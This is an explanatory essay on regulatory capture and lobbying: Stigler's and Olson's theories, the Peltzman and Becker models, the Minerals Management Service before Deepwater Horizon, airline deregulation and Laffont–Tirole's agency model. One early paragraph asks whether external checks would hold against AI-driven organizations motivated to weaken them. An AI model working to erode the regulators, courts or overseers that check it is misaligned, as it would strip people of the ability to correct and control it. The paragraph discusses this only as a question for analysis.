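# Regulatory capture and lobbying: how large firms have weakened the outside checks on them

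## What counts as a check, and what counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to turn its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Lobbying is paid or organized effort to influence officials. It is legal, and a firm can lobby heavily without capturing a regulator. Scholars have written about capture since at least the 1950s, mostly in the United States context. In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed the best-known theory of capture, that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators used the word for almost any failure by a regulator. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business school professor David Moss thought it was being used without enough evidence, and in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) they tried to define it so that claims of capture could be tested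 against the facts.

### The outside checks on a firm

An external check is a limit that somebody outside a firm imposes on it. Regulation is the most direct. An agency writes rules, grants or refuses permits, sends inspectors, and fines or closes firms that break the rules. All of this depends on practical matters, such as whether the agency has enough inspectors and whether they understand the machinery they inspect.

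The legislature passes the statute an agency enforces, votes the agency's budget and can call its officials in to explain themselves. Courts bind firms directly when injured people sue or prosecutors bring charges. They also review what agencies do, and a judge may overturn a rule because it gives industry too much or demands too much of it. Elections check firms only indirectly, since voters can remove officials who go easy on a company but not the company itself. The press gives voters, judges and legislators facts they would otherwise lack. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, count the press and judicial review among the main American defenses against capture, along with the procedure by which federal agencies publish draft rules and take public comments before making them final.

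Competitors are a different kind of check because they have no duty to protect anyone. A firm that overcharges loses customers if they can switch to a competitor and can tell the difference. Competition does much less to prevent harm to people who don't buy from the firm. For example, a driver buying fuel has little reason to know which company's oil well polluted a beach, and may not care.

Most of these checks depend on several people acting in turn. A voter worried about oil spills has to persuade a legislator to fund an agency, which then has to send an inspector who is willing to write up a violation. A firm that wants weaker oversight can target whichever person or body is easiest to influence.

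Firms also face internal limits. As a company grows, for instance, its people spend more of their time coordinating with one another. How much of the restraint on firms is internal and how much is external is an open question, and it bears on artificial intelligence. Some people fear an intelligence explosion, a hypothesized runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. One reply is that companies are already self-improving intelligences of a kind, able to do what no single member could and to reinvest the proceeds in getting better, and that none of them ever ran away. Whether this is reassuring depends on what stopped them, which is disputed. If it was internal limits, an organization built around AI may or may not have the same ones. If it was regulators, courts and rivals, it matters a good deal how well those checks have held up against organizations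 with the means and the motive to weaken them.

### Lobbying, bribery and capture

Bribery, the exchange of something valuable for an official act, is a crime. Moss and Carpenter think such explicit purchases are the exception in the United States. Unspoken exchanges of a favorable decision for a campaign contribution or the prospect of a later job are probably more common. An industry may not even need those if officials have come to share its view of the world. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

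Carpenter and Moss define capture as the result or process by which regulation, in law or in application, moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The words "in law" mean that an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency. A single lenient ruling is not capture, because regulators make mistakes. A rule that happens to suit large firms is not necessarily capture either, because a rule that serves the public well may also enrich somebody. Lobbying and bribery do not guarantee capture, since a company may lobby for years and lose, or bribe one inspector to stay silent without changing policy.

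Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a regulation worse than it could be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture the public would do better to scrap the regulation, or to replace it and its agency altogether. Moss and Carpenter put this into simple algebra. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost, and C the loss that capture causes. Let η be the net benefit a policy must deliver to be worth having, which may be zero. Without capture the regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong once B − K − C falls below η, so the dividing line lies at

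C′ = B − (η + K).

Suppose a rule brings $100 million a year in benefits, costs $60 million, and only has to break even to be worthwhile. Capture that wastes $30 million is weak because the public still comes out $10 million ahead, while capture that wastes $50 million is strong because the public ends up $10 million behind. If the rule had cost $90 million, wasting $30 million would also have been strong capture. The label therefore depends on how good the regulation was as well as how much the industry distorted it, and a thoroughly industry-minded agency can be weakly captured if its work is valuable enough. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare.

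Mid-twentieth-century scholars worried mostly about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out, typically through a licensing rule that no newcomer can afford to satisfy. In corrosive capture, industry pressure instead weakens or removes rules, or keeps officials from enforcing them. Carpenter and Moss believe that most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Their examples include the federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared state mortgage laws inapplicable to the national banks and thrifts they supervised.

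People who complain of capture often recommend deregulation. That makes sense when the problem is an entry barrier, because repealing it lets new firms in. But corrosive capture weakens regulation, so deregulating would complete what the industry started. If the damage is bad enough in such cases, Carpenter and Moss would rather replace the whole framework with one that binds the industry.

### What it takes to prove capture

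Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture. The person making it must define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be shown to be wrong. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's. And the industry must have acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is hard to measure. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between using the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and using economists' totals of costs and benefits. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that investigators could instead compare an agency's conduct with the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. But this test misses cases where an industry got its way when Congress wrote the statute, because an agency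 that carries out that statute faithfully will pass.

Most accusations of capture fail to establish action and intent. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that generations of researchers have found that regulators' decisions correlate with what industry wants, but few have ruled out the innocent explanations. Any regulation makes some people richer than others, so a search for winners will always find some. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which kept competitors off the air, and historians long attributed the decision to quiet pressure from the existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker went through the record and found no sign that the stations had applied improper pressure. The stations had little need to, since every major interest group, including listeners, wanted the band left as it was.

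The most quoted document in the field has a similar weakness. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be attorney general, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. "The part of wisdom," he wrote, "is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." Olney argued that the commission could be very useful to the railroads because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged.

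The letter is a forecast by an observer with a possible interest in the matter, as Carpenter and Moss point out, though scholars have treated it as proof that industry captured American regulation from the start. Olney did not report any decision the commission had made in the railroads' favor, or anything the railroads had done to obtain one. He was pleased that the commission was weak, but he attributed that weakness to the courts, which had cut down its functions. To show capture, a historian would need the commission's later rulings, a reason to think they served the public badly, and evidence that the railroads brought them about. The letter does show that a well-placed lawyer thought a tame regulator was better for his industry than none, but such a motive is weak evidence of capture.

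A standard this strict may miss real cases, because industries do not always leave records of their efforts. Carpenter and Moss concede this but accept it because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. So a failure to prove capture should not be taken to mean that none occurred. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, perhaps the closest thing to a demonstrated case, but even it does not meet their standard on action and intent.

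### The Minerals Management Service

The case that the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service looked about as strong as such cases get. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers, and roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the sea. The service, an Interior Department agency with some 1,600 employees, was responsible for the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to the oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds.

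A *Wall Street Journal* columnist called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. In *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, the law professor Honigsberg (2011) accused it of issuing deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granting hundreds of exemptions and letting companies draft the rules that applied to them. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a study of regulators with other duties, reviews reports by the department's inspector general. A 2008 investigation of the program that took royalties in the form of oil and gas found that nine employees had accepted meals, trips and other gifts from industry, and two admitted to sexual relationships with industry contacts. A 2010 report found that staff of the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, which oversaw drilling operations, had gone on hunting and fishing trips with the companies they regulated.

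The usual explanation was that the agency had conflicting duties. Strict safety regulation slows drilling, which reduces revenue, so an agency responsible for both safety and revenue would neglect safety. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar took this view when he announced, a month after the explosion, that he would divide the agency in three. Graham and Reilly (2011), co-chairs of the presidential commission on the spill, gave a broader explanation in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*. They told a House committee that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for access and faster permits together had often pushed the agency to put revenue and permits ahead of safety.

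Christopher Carrigan tested whether the conflict between revenue and safety had done the damage, and found little sign that it had. The revenue staff were concentrated in Colorado and the offshore staff near the Gulf, because the department had decided in 1982 to keep the two functions apart. They were so separate that the offshore staff failed to pass on production figures the auditors needed. If anything, Carrigan argues, regulation was hindering revenue collection. Congress had also let the agency fund part of its offshore work from rents, a decision critics emphasized. Those rents came only from leases not yet producing oil, so approving drilling permits too readily would have reduced the money, and Congress fixed the amount in advance anyway. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), The Regulatory Review's report of a seminar Carrigan gave, notes his point that the worst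 behavior in the scandals occurred mostly in the revenue unit, which did not regulate drilling.

Carrigan finds that US federal regulators with other duties perform worse on average. He also accepts that duties conflicted at the Minerals Management Service, where one division handled both leasing and safety. But he asks why the agency neglected safety, since an agency with conflicting goals could just as well have neglected leasing.

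His answer is politics. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases to encourage drilling, before the technology existed to do it safely. In 2006 it ordered the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf within a year, most of it previously off limits. The safety program's budget fell by 24 percent in real terms between 1983 and 1997. It then recovered, but the leasing budget grew faster. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. From 1982 to 1995, 22 of them dealt substantially with offshore regulation; from 1996 to 2009 only one did, and it was mainly about drilling on land. Voters also came to give economic growth more priority. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by nearly four to one that they would put the environment first, but by early 2010 growth was ahead by 15 percentage points.

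On this account, even the agency's closeness to the big oil companies has a respectable explanation. Nobody knew how to work in deep water, so officials helped the companies develop the technology and sent their few inspectors to smaller newcomers that they thought were more likely to cut corners. The major companies had a good safety record. In the 35 years before the disaster, offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels, around a fortieth of what came out of BP's well.

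The shift toward production is well documented, but whether it was a shift away from the public interest depends on how that interest is measured. The governing statute left the Interior Secretary to balance drilling against the environment, and later laws leaned toward drilling, so an agency that favored production was doing roughly what Congress wanted. Anyone who weighs costs and benefits instead can point to eleven deaths and economic losses that Graham and Reilly put in the tens of billions of dollars. The evidence on the industry's actions and intent is mixed. The industry did press for access and quicker permits, and Carrigan himself accepts that the Lake Charles trips give reason to suspect officials of compromising their duties in specific cases. But Congress, two presidents and much of the public were pushing the same way, so it is very hard to say how much of the shift the companies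 caused.

Carrigan's defense has a gap, though. He treats the wishes of politicians as an alternative to industry influence, but industry may have shaped those wishes. Oil companies also wanted more drilling, as he acknowledges, and they had every opportunity to say so in Washington. If their efforts produced the royalty waiver of 1995, the capture happened in Congress, and the agency's obedience is not evidence against it. The polls give Carrigan some support, since they suggest that politicians had reasons of their own, but Gallup asked about economic growth and the environment in general, not about whether people wanted fewer safety checks on oil rigs. Corrosive capture of the Minerals Management Service is plausible but unproven. Either way, the check failed. Graham and Reilly reported that federal rules did not even specify basic procedures for the pressure test that the crew misread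 before the blowout.

The diagnosis mattered for the remedy. Salazar abolished the agency on June 18, 2010, according to the department's OCS Safety Oversight Board, and its duties eventually went to three successors. Splitting up the agency was a sensible remedy for internal conflict, but it did little about pressure from Congress or the industry, which can influence a new bureau as easily as an old one. Carrigan concludes that the breakup barely changed how the staff worked together. Scrutiny from the press and Congress increased after the explosion, but not for long. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, and by August coverage was nearing its old level. Congress held 13 hearings touching on offshore regulation in 2010, seven in 2011 and three in 2012.

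## Why a small industry can defeat a large public

Newspapers soon lost interest in offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, but the oil companies stayed interested because drilling rules affect their profits every year. Economists have built a theory of regulation on this difference in stakes. It explains how an industry can get its way in a democracy even when its opponents hold nearly all the votes, nobody takes a bribe, and every voter behaves rationally. But seven years after George Stigler published the best-known version, Congress voted to end the protection of the industry that seemed to fit the theory best.

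### Why small groups organize and large ones don't

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest do not necessarily band together to pursue it, although social scientists had assumed they would. When a group lobbies successfully, it wins a collective good, meaning that every member gets it whether or not they helped pay for it. A rational and selfish member would therefore rather let the others pay.

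Suppose a proposed rule would bring each of five firms $30 million and cost each of 100 million people $2. The firms would gain $150 million and the public would lose $200 million, so the country would be $50 million worse off. If everyone understood the rule and voted on it directly, it would lose by a landslide.

But suppose that a $10 million campaign is enough to get the rule through Congress. Any one of the five firms would pay for the whole campaign, because it would still come out $20 million ahead if the other four contributed nothing. Olson calls such a group privileged, because at least one member has reason to buy the collective good alone. If the campaign costs $50 million instead, no firm will pay for it alone, but two firms could split the bill and each come out $5 million ahead. Each firm would still prefer that others pay, so they may fail to agree on who contributes. With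 only five firms, however, everyone can see who isn't contributing, and a firm that refuses to pay knows the others may give up too. Olson calls this an intermediate group and thinks that theory alone is not enough to predict whether it will succeed.

The public's position is much worse. Suppose a $10 million campaign against the rule would certainly kill it. Ten cents from each person would fund the campaign and save each of them $2. But one person's ten cents makes no difference to whether the campaign succeeds, and nobody will notice if it never arrives. So a rational person keeps the dime, however much they dislike the rule, and so does everyone else. Collecting the dimes by mail would cost more in postage than it raised. Olson called this kind of group latent. Most members of the public won't even hear about the rule, because finding out would take more than $2 worth of their time. The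 economist Anthony Downs had already called this rational ignorance.

Large groups sometimes organize, but Olson thought they normally need what he called a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that applies to each member separately. The American Medical Association, for example, helped to defend its members in malpractice suits and published journals that doctors needed. Doctors therefore had reason to join whatever they thought of its politics, and its lobbying power was a by-product of these services. Industry groups seldom need such incentives because they are often small. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

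Olson did not think that business as a whole had the same advantage as particular industries. On a broad national question, all businesses together are a latent group too. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics, with about half its money coming from some 5 percent of its members, yet people sometimes thought its support would doom a bill. By Olson's argument, then, an industry has its best chances in narrow fights over rules that hardly anyone else keeps track of.

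### What an industry wants from the state

In 1962, Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that state regulation of electric utilities lowered prices for consumers, and found none. This led Stigler to ask why such regulation existed and why nobody got rid of it. He answered in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit.

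Unlike a private firm, the state may force people to act against their will. Stigler lists four ways an industry might want it to use this power. The state can give the industry money, as when it paid the domestic airlines $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies through 1968, sometimes when they carried no mail. It can keep new competitors out. It can hold back substitutes for the industry's product and promote the things people use with it, so butter producers would like it to suppress margarine and encourage bread. And it can fix prices, which is useful even to an industry already closed to newcomers, because the firms inside may still undercut one another.

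Stigler argues that industries usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. If the government pays five firms $150 million a year, each gets $30 million. If ten more firms qualify, each gets $10 million, and more will keep arriving until the business is no more profitable than any other. A license that newcomers cannot get protects the original five. Stigler's main example was the quota on imported oil, which he thought cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his estimate, $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery. An industry should prefer cash only if newcomers would find it hard to expand supply.

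Regulators had been keeping new firms out. Stigler reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation used its power over insurance for new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. Interstate trucking companies needed a federal license, and the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though they hauled far more freight. Regulators were still receiving more than 5,000 applications a year when Stigler wrote.

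Stigler argues that voters don't throw out politicians who agree to what industries want because few people care enough about oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards to change their vote. A politician therefore cannot build a majority from the opponents of these policies. The industries do care, and a representative who turns down ten of them will face a challenger with ten generous backers. An industry offers votes and resources such as campaign contributions in return for regulation, and researchers have since tried to measure what that money buys.

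Stigler did not think an industry could get everything it wanted. Politics gives small firms more influence than their sales alone would. Under the oil import program, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day and the largest received 3.8 percent, which is not how an efficient cartel would have divided the business.

### What truck weights can show

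Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, and the railroads wanted state governments to stop them. He expected three things to raise a state's limit. Farmers would demand heavy trucks where many of them owned trucks. Railroads would object less where their average haul was long, since trucks could hardly compete on long routes. And the public would worry less about damage where the roads were good. His regression for four-wheel trucks in 48 states came out as

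limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 F + 0.0287 H + 0.2641 R,

where the limit is in thousands of pounds, F is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, H is the average rail haul in miles, and R is the percentage of the state's highways with a high-quality surface. Take two states with the same roads and the same share of farm trucks. If the average rail haul was 100 miles longer in one of them, its limit tended to be about 2,900 pounds higher. All three variables were statistically significant, and together they accounted for half of the variation between states.

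The results for six-wheel trucks were weaker. The same variables explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the t value for road quality was 1.15, below the usual significance threshold of about 2. Stigler nevertheless wrote that all three variables were significant.

The railroads may not have caused any of this. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat Daniel Carpenter's objection that states with long rail hauls may have been states with few people, where freight has to travel further and a heavy truck endangers fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. The road variable is also an odd one for Stigler's purposes, because it stands for the public's interest in preventing damage to its highways. For four-wheel trucks, the results matched his prediction, so the regression is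 partly evidence that states were looking after the public.

The farmers raise a different problem, because there were so many of them. American farms had nearly a million trucks in 1930, and farmers are one of Olson's standard examples of a latent group. Stigler still treats them as powerful. He suggests that when an industry has very many members, a political party will organize them. That is plausible, but it means that large groups sometimes win.

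A trucking rule that Stigler mentions in one sentence is better evidence than his regression. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to the road, so it is very hard to think of a public purpose for this rule.

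Stigler also looked at when states began to license eleven occupations, including barbers and embalmers. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was larger and more concentrated in cities, where its members could organize more easily. Nine of his 22 coefficients were significant, all in the expected direction, but he admitted the results were not robust.

### Why the industry doesn't get the monopoly price

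Regulated prices usually aren't as high as a monopolist would set them, though they should be if regulation were simply for sale to the industry. In 1976 Sam Peltzman, who had been Stigler's doctoral student, published a model that explains why they are lower. In the model, a politician cares about support, which both consumers and the industry can supply.

Let p be the price and π the industry's profit. The politician chooses p to maximize political support, M(p, π). Support falls when the price rises, because consumers resent it, and rises with profit, because the industry is grateful. Profit itself depends on the price, so π = f(p). The best price for the politician satisfies the first-order condition

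M_π · f′(p) = −M_p.

Here M_π is the support that an extra dollar of profit brings, f′(p) is the extra profit from a dollar increase in the price, and −M_p is the support that the same increase loses among consumers. The politician keeps raising the price until a further increase would lose as much support among consumers as it would gain from the industry.

At the monopoly price, profit is at its peak, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing. Consumers still appreciate the cut, so the politician makes it. At the competitive price, the industry earns no excess profit, and a small increase brings it a lot of money. The politician allows the increase unless consumers would punish it severely. The price therefore normally settles between the monopoly and competitive prices.

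For example, suppose an airline industry can carry a passenger for $20 and sells 100 − p million tickets a year at a fare of p dollars. The competitive fare is $20. A monopolist would charge $60 and make $1,600 million. Suppose also that each dollar added to the fare loses the politician as much support as the industry would withdraw if it lost $40 million. Raising the fare from $59 to $60 adds only $1 million to profit, so the politician would lose far more support from travelers than he would gain from the industry. The best fare for him is $40, at which the industry makes $1,200 million. If travelers paid more attention, so that the $40 million figure rose to $60 million, the best fare would drop to $30. At $80 million, it would drop to $20 and the industry would make no profit. Rational ignorance matters in this model because it determines how much support the politician loses when fares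 rise.

Peltzman's version is more believable than Stigler's but harder to refute. It fits any regulator who gives something to both consumers and the industry, which describes nearly every regulator. Testing it requires measuring each side's support independently or checking whether prices move in the predicted direction when that support changes.

In Peltzman's model, a politician balances the interests of competing groups. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker 1983) models a contest between the groups themselves. One group receives a subsidy and the other pays for it, and each decides how much to spend on political pressure. How well a group does depends on its size and on how efficiently it turns money and effort into pressure. It also depends on deadweight loss, the value that a tax or subsidy destroys by changing what people do. For example,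 if a flight costs the airline $20 per traveler and the fare is $40, a traveler willing to pay $30 stays home, and nobody gets the $10 by which the trip's value exceeds its cost.

This waste grows faster than the transfer. In the airline example, raising the fare from $20 to $40 costs travelers $1,400 million and gives the industry $1,200 million, so $200 million is wasted. Raising it to $60 costs travelers another $1,000 million but gives the industry only $400 million more. The second increase therefore gives travelers much more reason to resist than it gives the industry to push. Becker concludes that higher deadweight costs encourage pressure from those who pay for a transfer and discourage it from those who receive it. The same logic favors policies that correct a market failure, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. In Becker's model, the same political pressure can therefore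 produce both policies that serve the public and policies that favor the powerful.

This argument is weak because it relies on the losers to push back. If the deadweight loss in the five-firm example doubled from $50 million to $100 million, each member of the public would lose $2.50 instead of $2, and few would write to Congress about the extra 50 cents. Waste probably matters a good deal when some of the people paying for it are already organized, as large freight customers are, and little otherwise.

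Governments also keep choosing wasteful ways to help a group when cheaper ones are available. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) argue that the group may prefer the wasteful method. A price support for crops encourages people to stay in farming or take it up, which protects farmers' future power if a group's influence depends on its size. Stigler's refiners wanted an inefficient policy for the opposite reason, to keep newcomers out. The two explanations differ on whether the share of the money a newcomer takes matters more than the vote the newcomer adds.

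### The airlines lose their protection

The Civil Aeronautics Board should have been the theory's best case, because a few airlines had a great deal at stake in its decisions and the millions of travelers paying higher fares had almost no organization. Congress created the board in 1938, and it decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. Stigler pointed out in 1971 that it had never allowed a new trunk carrier, as the major airlines were known. Susan Dudley notes in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, that flights within a single state, which the board did not control, were much cheaper per mile.

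The travelers won anyway. In the mid-1970s Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on how the Civil Aeronautics Board affected fares, with the help of Stephen Breyer, then a law professor. President Jimmy Carter backed deregulation, and the economist Alfred Kahn became the board's chairman and began to loosen its rules. In 1978 Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act over the objections of most of the established airlines. The act ended federal control of fares and routes and provided for the board itself to close.

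Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to fit this into the theory by arguing that regulation had used up the benefits that once made it worth defending. The board held fares up but did not stop the airlines from competing in other ways, so they offered more flights, flew planes with more empty seats and spent more on service. Their costs rose toward the fares, and much of their rent (profit above the competitive level) disappeared. Travelers were still paying high prices, but the industry was no longer gaining much from them. Becker would expect support for a policy to collapse in that situation.

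This probably explains why the airlines' defense was weaker than it might have been, but not why most of them opposed deregulation at all. They turned out to have good reason to oppose it. *Surprises of Airline Deregulation* (Kahn, 1988) describes the following ten years as a time of price wars, bankruptcies and dismal profits. Recession and expensive fuel did some of the damage, but the airlines still seem to have had something to lose from deregulation.

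Another explanation gives more credit to politicians and ideas. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, summarizes the account by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk. They accept that industry had captured the regulators, but they think members of Congress used hearings to expose the favoritism, while economists supplied the analysis and reformers like Kahn took over the agencies. If this is right, it fills a gap in Olson's argument. Travelers did not have to organize, because a senator who wanted their gratitude could act on their behalf. It helped that travelers could easily understand a complicated issue by comparing the fares on either side of a state line.

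In 1970 and 1971, Peltzman served on a White House committee that was considering more competition in trucking and railroads, an experience he describes in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues. The truckers and their union, the Teamsters, lobbied hard against the idea. The railroads and the companies that shipped freight stood to gain from it but hardly lobbied at all, although they were capable of organizing. Peltzman's explanation is that businesses spend years learning to cope with a set of rules and do not want to start again. The plan died after the Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, called the committee in and told it that nearly every representative had some truckers and a Teamsters local in the district.

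Four years later Ford, by then president, told his economic advisers he wanted a trucking and railroad bill within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the old committee's list. Inflation had risen in the meantime, so politicians had more to gain from pointing to a large industry with falling prices. The government had also taken over the bankrupt Penn Central railroad, whose losses of several billion dollars appeared in the federal budget. Congress could ignore an expensive policy as long as shippers paid for it through their freight bills, but this became harder once it had to vote the money itself.

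The truckers fit the theory less well than the railroads do. The railroads' rents had gone by 1971, but by Peltzman's account the truckers and their unionized workers were the main beneficiaries of the rules. They had strong reasons and the means to defend the rules, but they lost. If the theory fits every case, whether or not the rules survive, it doesn't explain very much. Peltzman concedes that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins and ends.

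### How much of the theory survives

In a 2022 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman calls Stigler's picture of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative." He now defends a more modest claim. Industries often, perhaps usually, fight new regulation, as they did with the consumer reforms of the early twentieth century, the labor laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. But once an agency exists, the industry it regulates nearly always has a large say in what the agency does.

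According to the same essay, Stigler did not give up his generalizations easily. He had believed that regulators were ineffective before he came to believe that they were captured. When Peltzman's thesis research showed that federal deposit insurance had substantially reduced entry into banking, Stigler told him to return in six months "with the right answer." Peltzman could not find a different answer, and Stigler eventually accepted the result.

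Cary Coglianese, a law professor, thinks the words "as a rule" were the most obvious mistake in Stigler's article. In ProMarket, he adds that the evidence was crude and the main idea was not new. He also objects that Stigler treated an industry's members as if they always agreed, and legislators and agency staff as if they were the same people. Carrigan and Coglianese are a little less critical in their joint chapter. They note that Stigler himself wrote that large industries do not always get what they want, and they credit him with making scholars ask who gains from a regulation before assuming that it serves the public.

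The laws of the 1970s are hard to explain with Olson's theory as well as Stigler's. Clean air is a nearly perfect example of a collective good, and the people who breathe it are a clear example of what Olson called a latent group. He allowed that altruists might act for a large group without a selective incentive, but thought this usually had no practical importance. He seems to have been too pessimistic. His theory may still describe the years after a law passes, when public attention moves elsewhere and the companies keep sending lawyers to the agency.

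Even rules that an industry opposed can end up helping its largest members. Peltzman's examples are the tests that new drugs must pass and the banking reforms of 2010. Both impose heavy costs that a big firm can absorb more easily than a small one, and he blames the banking rules for the exit of many small banks. Stigler wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." That reasoning would suggest that the big firms wanted these rules all along, despite the industry's opposition.

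Carpenter thinks this is bad logic. In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, he points out that the established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", although they stood to benefit most from them. He also built a mathematical model of an agency that approves new products and has no favorites. The agency has dealt with older companies more often, so it is less uncertain about them and treats their products more leniently. The older companies do better year after year, just as they would if they had captured the agency, but only because the agency is more familiar with them. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the actual behavior of the Food and Drug Administration much better than Stigler's theory did.

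## When the regulator depends on the firm for information

The agency in Carpenter's model is easier on companies it knows well, but a regulator gets much of its information about a company from the company itself. A utility knows better than its regulator what electricity costs to produce, and an aircraft maker knows better than any inspector how its flight software behaves. Economists call this information asymmetry. Peltzman and Becker left it out of their models, in which everyone knows what a policy will do. In practice, a firm can get its way because officials never learn certain facts, or because they learn them and keep quiet.

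### Paying an agency to tell the truth

Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (working paper 1988, final version 1991) models a regulator that can hide what it learns about a firm's costs. The model has three levels. The firm, at the bottom, knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress, at the top, pays the firm but has neither the time nor the expertise to learn its costs. An agency between them sometimes discovers the costs. It can then prove them to Congress or pretend to have found nothing, but it can't forge evidence.

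Suppose the government wants a firm to build a water plant. The plant will cost $90 million if the firm is efficient and $100 million if it isn't, before the managers try to save any money. For the managers, the effort of saving $e million is as bad as losing $e²/40 million. The ideal saving is $20 million, because beyond that each extra dollar saved takes more than a dollar's worth of effort.

If Congress knows that the firm is inefficient, it can ask for a plant costing $80 million, cover that cost, and pay the managers $10 million for their effort. If Congress doesn't know, an efficient firm can take the same contract. It gets the cost down to $80 million by saving only $10 million, which takes $2.5 million worth of effort, and it still collects the $10 million. The other $7.5 million is its rent, the profit that a fully informed regulator would not have allowed. In general the rent is

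Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ),

where e is the saving that Congress expects from an inefficient firm, ψ is the cost of effort, and Δβ is the difference in cost between the two kinds of firm.

The efficient firm loses this rent if the agency reports that its costs are low, so it would pay up to $7.5 million for the agency's silence. An inefficient firm has no reason to buy that silence. Laffont and Tirole mention that, besides future jobs and campaign money, a firm can offer friendship or hold back public criticism of the agency. These are all less efficient than cash. A job offer may be worth less to the official than it costs the firm, and both risk a scandal. Let 1 + λ be the amount the firm must spend to give the agency a dollar's worth of benefit.

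Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for evidence that costs are low. Let s* be the agency's ordinary pay and s₁ its pay when it produces such evidence. To buy silence, the firm has to make up for the lost reward, which costs it (1 + λ)(s₁ − s*). The firm won't bother if this is at least as much as its rent. So honest reporting pays when

s₁ − s* ≥ Φ(e) / (1 + λ).

If a secret is worth $7.5 million to the firm, and the firm must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit, a reward of $3.75 million is enough. If the firm must spend only $1.25, the reward has to be $6 million. If favors cost nothing extra to pass on, the reward has to be the full $7.5 million.

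Congress funds these rewards through taxes, which do some economic damage. It can reduce the rewards by making the secret less valuable. It does this by requiring less cost-cutting from an inefficient firm, so that an efficient firm gains less by posing as one.

| Saving expected of an inefficient firm | Rent an efficient firm gets if the agency is silent | Smallest reward that keeps the agency honest, if $1 of benefit costs the firm $2 |
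|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $7.5 million | $3.75 million |
| $16 million | $5.5 million | $2.75 million |
| $14 million | $4.5 million | $2.25 million |

Suppose that two firms in three are efficient, that the agency learns the truth half the time, and that a dollar of tax revenue costs the economy $1.25. If the agency were incorruptible, Congress would do best to set a target of $16 million when the agency finds nothing. Because the firm might buy the agency's silence, the best target drops to $14 million. Some inefficient firms then spend more than they need to, but Congress gives away less rent and pays smaller rewards.

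Economists call this weakening the firm's incentives. The contract moves toward cost-plus, under which the government reimburses whatever the firm spends. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) notes in *Jean Tirole*, its account of the work behind Tirole's Nobel prize, weak incentives may look like poor regulation when they are a sensible defense against capture.

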